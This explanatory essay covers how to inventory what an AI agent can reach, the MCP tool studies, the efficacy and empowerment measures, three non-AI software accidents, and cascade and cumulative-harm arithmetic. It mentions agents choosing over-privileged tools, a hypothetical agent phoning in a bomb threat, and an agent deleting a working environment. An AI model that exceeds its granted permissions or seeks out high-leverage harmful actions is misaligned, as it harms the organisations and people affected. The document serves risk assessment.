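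Aviation is a more hopeful precedent. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that every aeroplane crash in the United States is investigated exhaustively, and that fatal accidents there now happen less than once in twenty million flight hours. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers found out exactly what had gone wrong and changed their methods. The page contrasts this with AI, which can behave in ways that nobody predicted.

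The contrast is fair when the question is why a model chose a harmful action, but less fair when it is how the action did so much damage, because an investigator can usually establish which credential the AI agent used, what the command affected and whether a copy of the data existed. Other companies could therefore learn a good deal about their own exposure from incidents with weak AI agents, if the company that suffered the loss is willing to publish what happened.

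## Listing what the AI agent can reach

An assessor needs to know, before anything has gone wrong, which credentials the AI agent could use and what they would give it access to. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's "effective authority" as every operation the agent can cause the deployment to carry out at a given moment, paired with the resource it acts on. This includes operations the agent can cause directly and those it can cause through a credential or tool server it can reach. Reading a folder and deleting it are therefore two entries, and reading a second folder is a third.

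The definition covers whatever the agent can cause, intended or not. It leaves out people and institutions outside the deployment who act on the agent's messages, so the assessor has to add them.

### Five kinds of affordance

| Affordance | Example | Where an assessor looks |
|---|---|---|
| Tools granted on purpose | A command that sends email | The agent's configuration and the code of each tool |
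| Permissions inherited from the user | Every folder the user can open | The user's account on each system |
| Credentials lying within reach | A password saved in a file the agent can read | Files, settings and tool servers |
| Connected services | A payroll system that imports a spreadsheet the agent edits | What each system passes on to others |
| People and institutions that act on a message | A supplier who ships goods when an order arrives | Who receives the agent's messages, and what they do next |

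Tools granted on purpose are the easiest to find because somebody chose them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) suggests the main classes: reading and writing files, running commands in a shell, using the network, sending messages, using credentials and calling other tools. Some tools are much broader than others. A tool that looks up a customer's order does one thing, while a shell lets the agent run any command that its account allows, so an assessor who finds a shell also has to examine the account.

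Even for a narrow tool, the list needs to include more than a name. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes limiting permissions at several levels, most of which also work as columns in the list. They include which tools the agent can see, what it can enter into each one (a recipient, a file path, an amount), how much data comes back, and how much authority it can give a sub-agent (a second AI agent that it sets to work). Without that detail, "can make payments" could mean £20 to one supplier or any sum to anyone.

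Permissions inherited from the user can make the list much longer. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code in projects called repositories. If the user connects it with an older type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can open. Summarizing the open issues in one repository would take only two read-only tools.

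The user's own permissions are often far too broad. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's finding that accounts in the cloud systems it analysed used only 1 per cent of their permissions. A person with an unused right to delete the archive seldom causes trouble, because they have no reason to delete it and may not know that they can. An AI agent that inherits the right may have a reason, and it can read descriptions of what its tools do. Parkinson and colleagues also cite a test with 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 agents picked a tool with more privilege than they needed in over 30 per cent of cases.

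Stray credentials may give an agent several routes to the same resource. Stein (2026) observes in *How are AI agents used?* that ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser if the user supplies the login, or through a tool that runs code if the user supplies an access token. An assessor who looked only for a Drive tool would miss the other two routes.

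An AI agent can affect a connected service without having a credential for it. In the payroll example, the agent has no account on the payroll system, but its figures still affect people's wages.

Messages are easy to overlook, partly because computer scientists usually model an agent and its user and leave out everyone else. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, also has to deal with third parties. They mention an airline's chatbot that authorised a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. They also discuss a hypothetical AI agent that is asked how to avoid a boring class and phones in a bomb threat. That agent needs only a telephone, because the school and the police would cause the disruption by responding to the threat.

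Riedl and Desai expect safety training to make agents refuse such a plan, but an assessor concerned about misalignment can't assume the training worked. An agent's weakness gives some protection when a message has to persuade a sceptical reader, but much less when the recipient has to respond to any message of that type, however clumsy.

Some entries on the list matter more in combination. Parkinson and colleagues adopt a rule that an agent should not have all three of these in one session: sensitive data, content from untrusted sources, and a way to send information out or change something. They also count expired permissions, because the agent still has the information it read while they lasted. The list should therefore include what the agent could open earlier in the session.

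A finished list may run to hundreds of lines. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) groups permissions by everyday consequences, such as spending, sending, deleting and accessing private information, instead of by the technical units that developers use. This grouping suits an assessor, who mainly wants to know where the agent could spend money or delete data. For an agent connected to machinery, physical movement would be a fifth group.

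### What 177,000 tools do

Companies seldom publish lists like this, but many of the tools are public. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. All use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most common open standard for connecting AI agents to tools. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools, often for a single service such as a calendar.

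Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star (a user's mark of interest), and added servers from the Smithery registry and two well-known lists. That gave 73,338 candidates. Stein used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to filter out documentation and unrelated code, and kept only servers with clearly defined tools, which left 19,388.

Claude then sorted the tools into three classes. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the AI agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. People with graduate degrees in machine learning labelled samples of the tools without seeing Claude's answers, and their labels matched Claude's 81 per cent of the time.

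| Class | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Although 64 per cent of the published tools only read or reason, tools that take actions accounted for 65 per cent of downloads in February 2026, up from 27 per cent in November 2024. Among tools from registered companies, their share rose from 21 to 71 per cent. Tools that control a browser or a whole computer drove much of the increase.

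Downloads are a rough measure of use, though, and Stein had figures for only 3,854 of the servers. The study also counts one installation as one use of every tool on the server, so if someone installs a server just to read files, its editing tools count too. It leaves out private tools and the ready-made connections inside products like ChatGPT. The shift towards action is probably real because it is so large, but the 65 per cent is not the proportion of AI agents' actions that change something.

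Tools that only read data can also be dangerous. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude rated actions by customers' AI agents for risk on a scale from 1 to 10. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4, while deploying fixes to working web applications averaged 3.6.

Stein estimated the stakes of each action tool from the occupation it supports, using a US survey that asks workers how their decisions usually affect other people and their employer's reputation and finances. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Fewer support high-stakes work, such as managing medication, filing taxes, navigating drones and generating legal documents. Many of these handle the less critical parts of a job. The medical tools, for instance, process images but do not authorise prescriptions. Finance was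 an exception to the general pattern, and the number of servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

The word "usually" in that survey is a problem for an assessor because a medium score doesn't rule out a very large loss from one action. A systems administrator's decisions usually have modest results, but the administrator can also delete a company's only database.

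From earlier research, Stein derives five attributes of tools that widen the range of actions open to AI agents:

1. The tools act instead of only reading.
2. They work in open environments, such as the whole web, instead of closed ones, such as one company's calendar. General-purpose tools of this kind make up only 14 per cent of the collection but 45 per cent of downloads.
3. They serve high-stakes tasks instead of low-stakes ones.
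4. People use them across many kinds of work and many countries. At present, software and IT account for 67 per cent of the tools, and the United States for about half of the downloads whose location Stein could identify.
5. AI helps to write them. It helped with 6 per cent of new servers in January 2025 and 62 per cent in February 2026.

Someone assessing a single deployment will mostly need the first three. Breadth of use matters more to a regulator, because a fault in one popular model can affect every agent built on it. AI authorship matters to both the assessor and the regulator, because an agent that can write and install its own tools can make the list out of date after it is finished.

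None of the five attributes measures how clever the model is. Stein treats the ability to pursue complicated goals separately and says it depends on the model and its memory.

General-purpose tools also limit this exercise. Stein's method can't classify what agents do with them, because an agent can use a browser to read the news or to empty a bank account. An assessor can partly address this by listing the accounts the browser is logged in to.

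### Measuring how far an AI agent can change its surroundings

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose a measure called efficacy. It combines how much control an AI agent has over its environment with how consequential that environment is for people. Control runs from observation only to comprehensive, which means close to full control. An environment can be simulated, mediated or physical. In a mediated one, the agent affects the real world only through people who interpret or carry out what it produces. In a physical one, it can move or alter things itself. The scores run from 0 to 5:

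| Control | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

An agent with few options in a physical environment scores as high as one with considerable control over a mediated environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the same model may get very different scores depending on its tools and surroundings.

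However, some actions don't fit any of the columns. An AI agent that deletes a customer database is not in a simulation, doesn't need a person to carry out the deletion, and doesn't handle any physical object. This action probably belongs in the physical column, since the loss can be as permanent as physical damage. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the matrix only as initial guidance and suggest speed, scale and reversibility as possible additions. These roughly match the rate, amount and threshold of the injury model.

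One way to measure control more exactly is empowerment, a quantity from information theory. It is roughly how much an agent's choice of action can change what happens later. In the simplest case, where each action has one certain result, empowerment over a single step is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. An agent in a room with four doors has 2 bits of empowerment if the doors lead to four different places, and zero if they all lead to the same corridor.

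Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured a version of this in AI agents. They estimated how much knowing an agent's action helps an observer predict the state of the world some steps later, beyond what the current state already shows. The agent's empowerment is the average of this over the situations it reached. In a text-based game on a five-by-five grid, an agent shut in by fixed boxes could only move between two squares and scored very low. The score was higher with an open path, and higher still with boxes the agent could push. In games and in more realistic web and tool tasks, empowerment correlated strongly with average success.

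Empowerment doesn't measure the value of the outcomes. An agent that can only choose among 16 fonts has 4 bits of empowerment, while one that can only keep or delete the sole copy of a database has 1 bit. Song and colleagues deliberately leave out goals and rewards because they want to detect abilities that nobody thought to test. That is a sensible aim, but the omission means an assessor can't tell from the score which deployment is more dangerous.

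Their version also depends on what the agent usually does. If the second agent deletes the database at one opportunity in a thousand, it scores only about 0.01 bits for that step, although the company can still lose everything. A weak agent will tend to score low even if it has the same permissions as a strong one, because it often gets stuck. The original definition avoids this problem by measuring the most influence an agent could have. But it counts only effects on what the agent itself later perceives, so it misses damage in a system that the agent never looks at.

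### Connections to consequential systems

Institutional reports describe the links between AI and infrastructure mostly in general terms. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 333 sources for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, an engineering safety charity. It reports that operators of critical infrastructure widely use AI for tasks such as detecting faults, predicting when equipment needs maintenance and managing supply chains. Financial firms use it to trade at high speed, evaluate credit and detect fraud.

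These uses give AI very different amounts of control. A system that predicts a pump failure may only warn an engineer, while a trading system can buy and sell without waiting for anyone. Many of these systems are also built for one job, and are not AI agents with a choice of tools. Coldicutt and colleagues expect the growing use of general-purpose AI in infrastructure to create risks that current assurance methods, which check that a system meets its safety requirements, can't handle. The uses listed in their review support the claim that AI is common around infrastructure, but don't show how often an AI agent can operate the machinery.

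The evidence is better for software. In a separate study of its coding tool, Anthropic reported that the share of GitHub projects with activity by coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. Access to software can have physical consequences, because the program an agent edits may schedule a hospital's operations or run a warehouse.

Anthropic also estimated how often deployed AI agents do things that nobody can undo, such as emailing a customer. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) by its customers' agents, 0.8 per cent (about 8,000) appeared irreversible. About 80 per cent of calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent seemed to have a person involved in some way.

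These figures are fairly reassuring about the average action, but less so about the average deployment. If irreversible calls were spread evenly across all agents, an agent that made 100 calls would have about a 55 per cent chance of taking at least one irreversible action. In practice, these calls probably cluster in deployments built to send messages or make payments. Many irreversible actions, such as sending most emails, are also harmless.

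The estimates come from one provider in late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude judged each call in isolation. Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the 73 per cent figure is an upper bound. Reversibility is also hard to judge from a single call, because a deletion is reversible only if somebody kept a copy.

In a survey that Stein cites, 68 per cent of organisations deploying agents limited how many steps an agent could take before a person intervened, typically to ten or fewer, but an agent under such a limit can still do harm in its first step.

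### How a list goes wrong

An assessor may record the permissions that somebody intended to grant instead of those in force. In December 2025, an Amazon service that shows customers their cloud spending went down in one region. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* includes two accounts of the cause. According to reports, engineers let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes, and it deleted and recreated part of the working environment, causing an interruption of about 13 hours. Amazon blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that an account can use) and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". Even if Amazon is right that the AI was not at fault, a list of the expected permissions would have been wrong.

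The agent may have broader permissions than the list shows. This error is hard to notice because, unlike a permission that is too narrow, it doesn't make any task fail, so no one complains. It becomes apparent when the agent does something the list says it can't. An assessor can find it earlier by looking up the permissions the agent's account has on each system and testing whether the system refuses a harmless action that isn't on the list.

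A correct list can also become outdated. Anthropic found that new users of its coding tool let it act without manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. An entry such as "deletes files, with approval" may therefore stop being true as the user gains experience. Fortune (2026) describes a developer who let an AI agent make and carry out changes from start to finish, lost data, and recovered it with help from Amazon's support staff.

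Tool descriptions can mislead the assessor too. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used an AI-based checker to compare the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code, and found that 9.93 per cent did not match. Descriptions that overstated what a tool did were particularly common. These make the list of what the agent can reach too long, which is safer than making it too short. Descriptions that omit some of a tool's effects are more worrying. In one of the paper's illustrations, a tool described as only looking up the weather also stores the city, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. An omission like this shows up as a change that nobody can match to a listed action. Running the tool on a test system and checking what changed will often reveal it sooner.

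A list can also be accurate but stop at the first connected system. In the payroll example, an assessor might record that the AI agent can edit a spreadsheet and give the entry low priority. Any damage would then appear in the payroll system, which isn't on the list. The cause may take a while to trace, because the payroll system's log may show only a routine import under the system's own account.

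Following every connection is impractical, since a browser alone connects the agent to much of the internet. A workable rule is to go one connection past whatever the agent can change directly, and to continue only where the next system contains something valuable or dangerous. How far the effects spread from there depends on how tightly the systems are coupled. If nobody knows what lies beyond a connection, the assessor should write that down, because readers could mistake a blank entry for a safe one.

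## Finding the single actions that release large harm

Most entries on the list of what an AI agent can reach could do little damage. The assessor now has to find the few where one action could release a very large harm. The effort an action takes is a poor guide, because the action only triggers the harm, and the hazard determines how large it is. A burning match gives out about one kilojoule of heat, but it can ignite natural gas, which gives out about 50,000 kilojoules per kilogram when it burns.

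A hazard can also exist without anything to trigger it. *Accidents, Normal*, by the sociologist Charles Perrow, describes a vapour cloud that could have wiped out a Florida suburb, but it was night and there were no cars or trucks around to provide a spark. The danger was as large as it would have been at midday, but nobody could have judged its size from the damage.

### What makes an action highly leveraged

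Leverage, the harm relative to the skill and effort behind it, is highest when five conditions hold together:

1. The hazard is large. An action can't release more than people have stored or connected, so an AI agent that can only spend from a prepaid card holding £500 can't lose more than £500.
2. One step releases it. If a colleague has to confirm a payment, the AI agent must also deceive the colleague, which a weak one will probably do badly.
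3. The system is tightly coupled, so the effect reaches other parts before anything absorbs it.
4. The effects arrive faster than people can respond.
5. There is no way back, or the way back is slow and expensive.

Removing one of the conditions that let a single action cause large harm can be enough to prevent it. For example, if a system keeps deleted records for thirty days, staff can restore them, unless the AI agent can also erase the retained copies.

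Most of the conditions are matters of degree, so an assessor should write down times and amounts instead of ticking boxes. The same action may be tolerable on a weekday morning, when staff can respond quickly, and ruinous on a Sunday night. Many actions that meet all five conditions will look routine because somebody performs them every day without trouble.

### Three accidents without AI

Three companies lost control of fairly simple automation during routine work, in 2012, 2024 and 2025. No AI model made any of the important decisions. The official accounts are detailed enough to show how these small events caused large damage.

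Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened to it. Knight used a program called a router, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In 2003 Knight stopped using one of the router's functions but left the code on its servers. Two years later it moved the counter that signalled to this function when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. The new software reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on the old function.

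On 1 August, customers' orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started the old code, which no longer had a way to stop. From 212 customer orders, the router produced 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The company lost more than $460 million, which took it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (Los Angeles Times, 2013). If the loss had grown evenly, each minute would have cost about $10 million, and stopping after five minutes would have saved roughly $400 million.

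People had chances to stop the failure. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The account where the unwanted positions gathered had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to the router. Senior staff saw the positions growing but had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect. Technicians attempting a repair made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which caused those servers to run the old code too.

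Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks used test data to quote live prices. It fixed that fault but did not ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders. The SEC (2013) later announced a $12 million penalty, its first under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the market.

The CrowdStrike accident spread much further. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs partly in the kernel, the most privileged part of an operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent Windows machines an update to help detect new methods of attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) classifies the update as configuration data, not code, and distinguishes this kind of content from the product's AI models.

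The update required the software to examine 21 values, but the software supplied only 20. When it tried to read the missing one, it read past the end of the list in memory, and Windows crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody had noticed the mismatch because the tests and the earlier updates of this type, which had worked, accepted anything in the 21st place. The program that checked updates before release was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

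CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that by then it had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not repair those that had crashed. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that someone had to get direct access to each affected computer to install the repair.

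Tully and colleagues were already scanning the internet services of US hospitals to detect ransomware attacks. On the day of the update, they found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Of the 1,098 disrupted services, 239 were directly connected to patient care, such as access to medical scans and fetal monitoring. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8 per cent took more than two days. Scans from outside can't show why each service failed or whether any patient was harmed. But the timing is hard to explain without the update, because one measure rose from an average of 6 failures a day beforehand to 128 that day.

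Estimates of the cost come from models. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the direct loss to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Parametrix sells insurance against outages, so it has some interest in a high estimate. Insurers expected to pay much less, and Fortune (2024) reported estimates of insured losses from two other firms that ranged from $300 million to $1.5 billion.

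In October 2025, a timing fault disrupted Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing to other companies. Many AWS services depend on a database called DynamoDB. Programs find the database by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one program creates plans for which addresses to list, and three copies of another program carry them out.

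Late on 19 October one of the copies became unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use. By the time it reached DynamoDB's entry, a faster copy had installed an even newer plan there, and the slow copy overwrote that plan with its own. The faster copy then deleted the slow copy's plan in a routine clean-up because it was out of date. That removed every address from the entry, so programs could no longer find the database, and the automation couldn't repair it.

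Engineers identified the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours. TechRadar's *Downtime caused historic issues in 2025* (2025) cites a count of more than 17 million user reports worldwide. The risk-analysis firm CyberCube estimated that the outage had affected nearly 70,000 organisations. It put the insured loss between $38 million and $581 million, according to Risk & Insurance's *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M* (2025).

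| | Knight Capital | CrowdStrike | Amazon Web Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The firm's money, which the router could commit without anyone's approval | Software that could crash millions of computers | An address entry that a program could empty, cutting off a database that others needed |
| Trigger | Ordinary orders reaching a server with old code | The release of one faulty update | A clean-up that deleted a plan still in use |
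| Coupling | Orders went straight to the exchanges, which filled them | Computers everywhere took the update within minutes of each other | Customers and other AWS services relied on the same entry |
| Missing barrier | An automatic stop at a limit on orders or money | Release to a few computers first | A check for newer plans at the moment of writing, and a bar on deleting the plan in use |

The AWS column fits the energy model loosely, because the harm came from something that stopped arriving, as frostbite comes from a lack of heat. The barriers are ordinary, though. CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but it did not do this for its rapid updates, which had to go out quickly.

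The accidents show that a system needs very little intelligence at the moment it releases the harm. Knight's old code could do one thing, and the AWS clean-up only compared the ages of plans. People supplied everything else, including the permissions, the connections and the money. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, wrote that the harm AI could do at the time was limited to the power people put directly in its control. At Knight, that limit would have been several billion dollars.

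None of the programs had a bad objective, however, so the accidents don't show how often a misaligned AI agent would take such an action, or that a weak one could always do so on purpose. CrowdStrike's own testers missed the flaw in its software, and a weak AI agent that wanted to crash the computers would probably have missed it too. Knight's loss is more worrying because it took only a long run of unwanted orders, which anything with permission to trade and no limit can send.

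These are three of the most expensive software accidents on record, and nobody counts the clean-ups and updates that caused no trouble, so they are good evidence of how large a loss can be but not of how likely one is.

### Coupling and normal accidents

Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Four things went wrong. Three of them had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of the four alone. Together, the four problems produced misleading readings, and the operators made the accident worse by following their training.

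Perrow sorts systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't readily understand. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so operators can't delay a process, change the order of its steps or find a substitute for a missing part. A dam is simple but tightly coupled. When part of it fails, everyone can see what is happening, but it may be impossible to stop. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can take an absent teacher's class and there is usually time to reverse a bad decision.

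A nuclear plant has both properties. Perrow argues that in such a system, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way that gets past the safeguards. He calls the resulting accident "normal" because it is inherent in the system, even though it may be very rare. Accidents in which a single component fails are preventable and far more common.

A single action can cause large harm even in a simple system, as the dam shows. Tight coupling mostly increases the loss, while complexity makes an assessor more likely to overlook the action that could cause it, because that action may not look dangerous. Someone listing what the AWS programs could do might well have written "deletes old plans" and moved on. Knight's technicians had the same difficulty when they removed working software.

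High reliability theory began as a reply to Perrow. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied organisations such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which seemed to have very few accidents despite the dangers. They attributed this to training, a high priority on safety, backup equipment, and front-line staff who had the authority to act on what they saw. If they are right, a well-run organisation can operate a dangerous system safely for a very long time.

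*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that both camps misjudged their examples. It argues that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the airspace into sectors, limited what passes between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) concludes that such cases support Perrow, and adds that landing on an aircraft carrier has a relatively high accident rate anyway.

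Perrow's chart of industries matches their accident records poorly. It puts aircraft and nuclear weapons among the systems most prone to accidents, although airlines have a remarkably low accident rate and no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident. It puts most manufacturing at the safe end, although many oil refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. Leveson and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the chart leaving out how hazardous each industry is. A teddy bear factory may be as complex as a refinery, but it doesn't carry the same risk of explosion. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred how tightly coupled an industry was from how often it had accidents.

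Leveson and colleagues also reject the idea that an industry has a fixed amount of coupling. Engineers choose how much to accept, usually in exchange for efficiency, so two plants that make the same product can differ. This is probably the most useful point in the dispute for assessing an AI agent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly says that applying Perrow to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the relevant interactions. An assessor who knows that finance is tightly coupled still has to find out whether a given payment goes out at once or waits until the evening, when a person could still cancel it.

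Perrow holds that backups add complexity and encourage people to take risks. Leveson's group accepts this but objects that engineers have many other ways to make a system safer. Dulac and colleagues give the example of a reactor in Michigan that partly melted in 1966 after a piece of metal added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant. AWS ran three copies of its program to make the service more resilient, and the fault arose between two of them.

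Williams and Yampolskiy describe other researchers' attempt to reconcile the theories by looking at how organisations change. Good procedures work for years, the good record makes people complacent, and everyday practice slowly departs from them. Then an emergency makes the parts depend on one another again, and nobody is ready for it. On this view, high reliability theory describes the years when the procedures work, and normal accident theory describes how those years end. CrowdStrike's account has a little of this, since the company lists the success of earlier updates among its reasons for sending out the July one.

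Even an action that can release large harm seldom ends in catastrophe. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same potential for harm. None caused a comparable disaster, because the wind, the time of day or the number of people nearby was different. A company whose AI agent has never caused a disaster may likewise only have been lucky with the circumstances.

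### How one failure becomes many

A short calculation shows how much coupling can matter. Suppose that each failure causes, on average, *m* further failures. The original failure then causes *m* others, those cause *m*² between them, and so on. The expected total, including the original, is

1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1/(1 − *m*),

as long as *m* is below 1. Epidemiologists use the same sum for an infection that is dying out. The total is 2 when *m* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99.

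When *m* is close to 1, a small increase greatly raises the expected number of failures. Raising *m* from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about a fifth of a failure to the expected total, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten. If *m* is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit. A real cascade might still die out early by luck, but otherwise it continues until somebody stops it or there is little left that can fail.

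Cascades also vary widely in size around the average. Suppose the number of further failures that each failure causes follows the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counting independent events. With *m* at 0.9, about 41 per cent of cascades end with the original failure, although the average cascade contains ten failures. A team that has seen three faults cause no further failures could easily mistake its system for a loosely coupled one.

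The formula assumes that *m* stays the same, that failures don't influence one another except by causing new ones, and that there is always something left to fail. Real networks violate all three assumptions. Some parts also have far more connections than others, and CrowdStrike's update reached millions of computers directly. If the trigger causes *k* failures at once and each of those spreads as before, the expected total is 1 + *k*/(1 − *m*). With *k* at 1,000 and *m* at only 0.5, that comes to 2,001. An assessor who looks only at how failures spread from one computer to the next would miss most of the danger in such an action.

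In the AWS outage, *m* also changed. While the database was unreachable, the program that manages Amazon's physical servers lost its leases on them, which are short-term claims that it has to keep renewing. When the database came back, the program tried to renew so many leases that they expired before it could finish, and each expiry added more work. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established procedure for it. They limited new work and restarted machines, and had all the leases back at 5:28 in the morning, three hours after the original fault was gone.

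That left a backlog of network settings, so new servers started without working connections. A program that checks the health of AWS's equipment then began marking some healthy machines as faulty and removing them from service, then returning them when they passed the next check. The extra checking overloaded the program, and the overload led to the automatic removal of more capacity. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 by turning off automatic removal. Late in the morning, failures were causing further failures in ways unrelated to the empty address entry.

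Other features of a network keep *m* down. Servers that were already running when the AWS outage began stayed healthy, and customers with copies of their tables in other regions could still use those copies. In a finite network, fewer parts are left to break as a failure spreads, and people repair some parts while others are still failing.

The formula leaves out time, which may be its most serious limitation for this purpose. People have many chances to interrupt a cascade that takes a month to reach 100 systems, but none if it takes a minute. Nobody is likely to know *m* for a particular deployment in advance, either. If an assessor can say only that *m* lies between 0.9 and 0.99, the expected total is somewhere between 10 and 100. The assessor would probably learn more by finding out who can cut the connection and how long that takes.

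## Counting harm that builds up from many small actions

An AI agent can do damage in amounts too small for anyone to report, and the damage adds up if the agent affects enough people, runs in enough copies or repeats the action for long enough. An assessor who checks only the actions that might each cause a large harm can miss this total. Haddon distinguished sudden from gradual harm in a similar way, using the example of toxic gas, which causes an "injury" in one large dose and a "disease" in small doses over years.

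Haddon suggested calling damage an injury if it shows within 48 hours. He suspected that people distinguish injury from disease because the cause of an injury, such as a spear or a falling tree, is usually obvious, whereas a disease may appear long after the exposure that caused it. The same kind of delay makes weak AI agents harder to control. Staff can easily switch off a weak agent, and they have months to do so when the harm is slow, but they won't if they haven't connected the harm with the agent.

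### A simple program with a bad objective

DialecticEel (2022) argued in *Misalignment Harms Can Be Caused by Low Intelligence Systems* that a very simple program can do severe harm if it interacts with people for long enough. The main example is a recommender, a program that chooses which posts or videos to show each user. Companies often tune their products with A/B tests, which show two versions to different groups and compare their scores. The score usually measures engagement (such as clicks or viewing time) or profit, not users' wellbeing.

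The essay writes a company's total effect on a person, Δ*H*, as a sum over time of how strongly the company affects that person at each moment. As an approximation,

|Δ*H*| ≈ average strength of interaction × *T*,

where *T* is the total time the person is exposed. The program's intelligence doesn't appear in the formula. A cleverer program might increase the strength of the interaction, but so might more potent content. DialecticEel imagines a post so convincing that everyone who reads it gives all their money to the company. A program that merely tracked which posts earned the most would soon show it to everybody.

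If a recommender wastes 2 minutes a day for each of 50 million people, the total loss is 100 million minutes, or about 190 person-years, every day. Each person loses about 12 hours a year, which few would notice.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent in an office. If it handles 20,000 refund requests a day and wrongly refuses one in 50, at an average of £8 each, customers lose £3,200 a day and almost £1.2 million a year. An audit after a month would limit the loss to about £100,000.

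The approximation assumes that small effects simply add up. The total is too high if people recover from some of them, and too low if the effects continue after the exposure ends. An average can also hide benefits to some people and harm to others. Arithmetic also cannot show whether 2 minutes lost by each of 50 million people is as bad as a year lost by each of 190.

A recommender that maximises engagement usually does what its operator wants, but its objective conflicts with its users' interests. This affects who has a reason to fix the problem, but not the total harm.

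### Who finds the harmful content

DialecticEel's essay cited clinical trials as an example of simple statistics with large effects on health. A commenter called Dagon objected that a trial only checks a treatment after people have done the difficult work of finding it. Dagon argued that finding or creating an irresistible post would likewise almost certainly take a complex model, and that the post might have to be different for each person.

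DialecticEel answered that the program doesn't have to do this work. If such content exists, a simple method can select it by trying different posts and favouring the ones that have done best. If it doesn't exist, people have an incentive to create it, because the platform shows content that suits its objective to a large audience.

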